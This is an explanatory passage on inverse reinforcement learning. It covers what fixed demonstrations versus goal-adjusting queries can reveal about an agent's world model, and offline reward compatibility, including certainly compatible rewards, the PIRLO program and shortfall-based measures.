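An observer can be unable to predict one choice, while a learner can recover a whole transition model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt worked on both papers, and the results are consistent because only the learner can change the agent's goal. The observer has a fixed record of an agent pursuing one goal, in which each choice shows only that one option was at least as good as another. The learner can keep adjusting the goal until the agent's choice changes, and can work out a probability from the point at which that happens.

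In the medical example, though, the competing world models predict the same results for treatments 0 and 1 in the original environment, so agents using them could give the same answers to questions about it. To tell the models apart, the learner would need to ask about plans that include the second drug, and the agent would have to be competent at carrying them out. The learner could then treat "give the second drug with treatment 1" as an action and recover its transition probabilities like those of any other action.

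Richens and colleagues describe a related limit. If two parts of the state change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one influences the other. An agent can pursue any goal in its own environment without knowing this, but it may need to know if someone intervenes on one of them from outside.

Batra's earlier result is also consistent with this one, although it left 600 numbers undetermined even when the learner knew the best actions for every reward. Those rewards depended only on the current state and action, whereas the goals here depend on how many times a particular transition has occurred. The agent's choices therefore carry information about that transition's probability.

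Expert demonstrations are usually a fixed record of a few goals and often leave out some actions, so the negative result is more relevant to them. If the expert is still available, a learner could ask them whether seven or fewer successes in ten uses of drug B are more likely than eight or more. The answer would show what the expert believes about the drug without anyone having to administer it.

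### Rewards that the recordings can confirm

The same gaps affect a learner inferring the expert's goal, because whether a reward explains a choice depends on what the alternatives would have led to. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) handle this by considering every transition model that agrees with the recorded pairs. A reward is certainly compatible with the data if the expert's policy is optimal under all of these models, and possibly compatible if it is optimal under at least one. The policy only has to be optimal from the usual starting states, so the learner doesn't need the expert's actions in states the expert never enters.

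In the goal-or-dead-end example, action $a$ reaches the goal, worth 10, with probability 0.8, and the untried action $b$ reaches it with an unknown probability $p$. If a candidate reward gives $b$ an immediate score of $x$ and gives $a$ none, then without discounting $a$ is worth 8 and $b$ is worth $x + 10p$. The reward is certainly compatible if $x$ is at most −2, because $a$ is then at least as good even if $b$ always reaches the goal. If $x$ is above 8, the reward is incompatible, because $b$ is better even if it always fails. For values of $x$ between these limits, compatibility depends on $p$.

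Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this gap without more data or further assumptions. The certainly compatible rewards are the largest set of compatible rewards the data can identify, and the possibly compatible ones are the smallest identifiable set that includes every compatible reward. If the data cover every pair, the two sets are equal. For example, if the learner found out that $b$ works half the time, the reward would be compatible exactly when $x$ is at most 3.

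The set of certainly compatible rewards becomes nearly useless when all the recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and time step. Any untaken action might lead to the same next states, with the same probabilities, as the expert's action. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate scores, so every certainly compatible reward must score the expert's action at least as high as any alternative in each state the expert visits.

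This excludes many realistic goals. Suppose a clinician gives a drug with unpleasant side effects because patients recover on it. The true reward gives the drug a lower immediate score than no treatment, and untreated patients might recover just as often, so this reward isn't certainly compatible. The remaining rewards include one that gives every action the same score, which fits any behaviour, and one that rewards the expert's actions for their own sake, which amounts to copying the expert.

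Recordings of other behaviour can change this, unlike more recordings of the same expert. If the learner knows where an untaken action leads, and the expert's action leads somewhere different, then some certainly compatible reward gives the untaken action a higher immediate score. In the clinical example, a few records of untreated patients might therefore be more useful than thousands more of treated ones.

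With limited data, the learner is also unsure about the recorded pairs. Lazzati and colleagues' program, PIRLO, calculates the highest and lowest value each action could have under any transition model within the sampling error. It confirms a reward only if the lowest value of the expert's action is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. With high probability, every reward it confirms is compatible and every reward it rejects is incompatible. It leaves the rest undecided. These results depend on the expert being optimal, as do the regions that Chou and colleagues could mark as certainly forbidden.

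One proposed use of PIRLO is to check rewards that other methods produce, and it has been tried on highway driving data. The version with a guarantee requires more data than the version without one. Its bound on the number of recordings includes a term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64. Without the guarantee, the growth is at most the fourth power, so doubling the length multiplies the term by at most 16.

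### Measuring how nearly a reward fits

A strict test of compatibility rejects a reward that almost explains the expert's behaviour along with one that doesn't explain it at all. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, instead measure how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy under a given reward:

$$J^*(r) - J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the highest total reward that any policy can expect and $J^{E}(r)$ is what the expert's policy can expect. In their example, the expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and another gives 0, 1 and 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the expert's shortfall is only 0.01 under one and 1 under the other.

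The learner accepts every reward whose shortfall is below a chosen threshold. If its estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, it can misclassify only rewards whose true shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If the expert's true shortfall is known to lie in some range, the learner can measure how far each reward's shortfall is from that range.

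The measure is especially useful when there are many states. Suppose a million equally common states each have the same two actions. The reward for $a_1$ must be the same in every state and at most 1, and $a_2$ always earns 0. If the expert always takes $a_1$, any reward from 0 to 1 for that action makes the expert optimal. If the expert takes $a_2$ in just one state, only a reward of 0 makes the expert optimal. To find the exact set of compatible rewards, a learner therefore has to see the expert's choice in every state. But even if $a_1$ earns 1, that one exception lowers the expert's average reward by only one millionth, so a learner that measures the shortfall can safely miss it.

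The shortfall still depends on unobserved transitions. In the goal-or-dead-end example, if $x$ is −1.9, the shortfall is at most 0.1 whatever $b$ does, so the learner can accept the reward as very nearly compatible. If $x$ is 0, the shortfall could be anything from 0 to 2. Lazzati and colleagues show that fixed recordings with partial coverage require "robust" versions of the measure, and they provide these versions and a program that uses them. The program needs more recordings when coverage is thinner.

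A small shortfall also barely constrains how a reward ranks the options the expert didn't choose. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup has the same shortfall of 0.01 as the one that ranks cake highest. If there are no muffins left, a learner would choose the soup under the first reward and the cake under the second, and the demonstrations support both rewards equally well.
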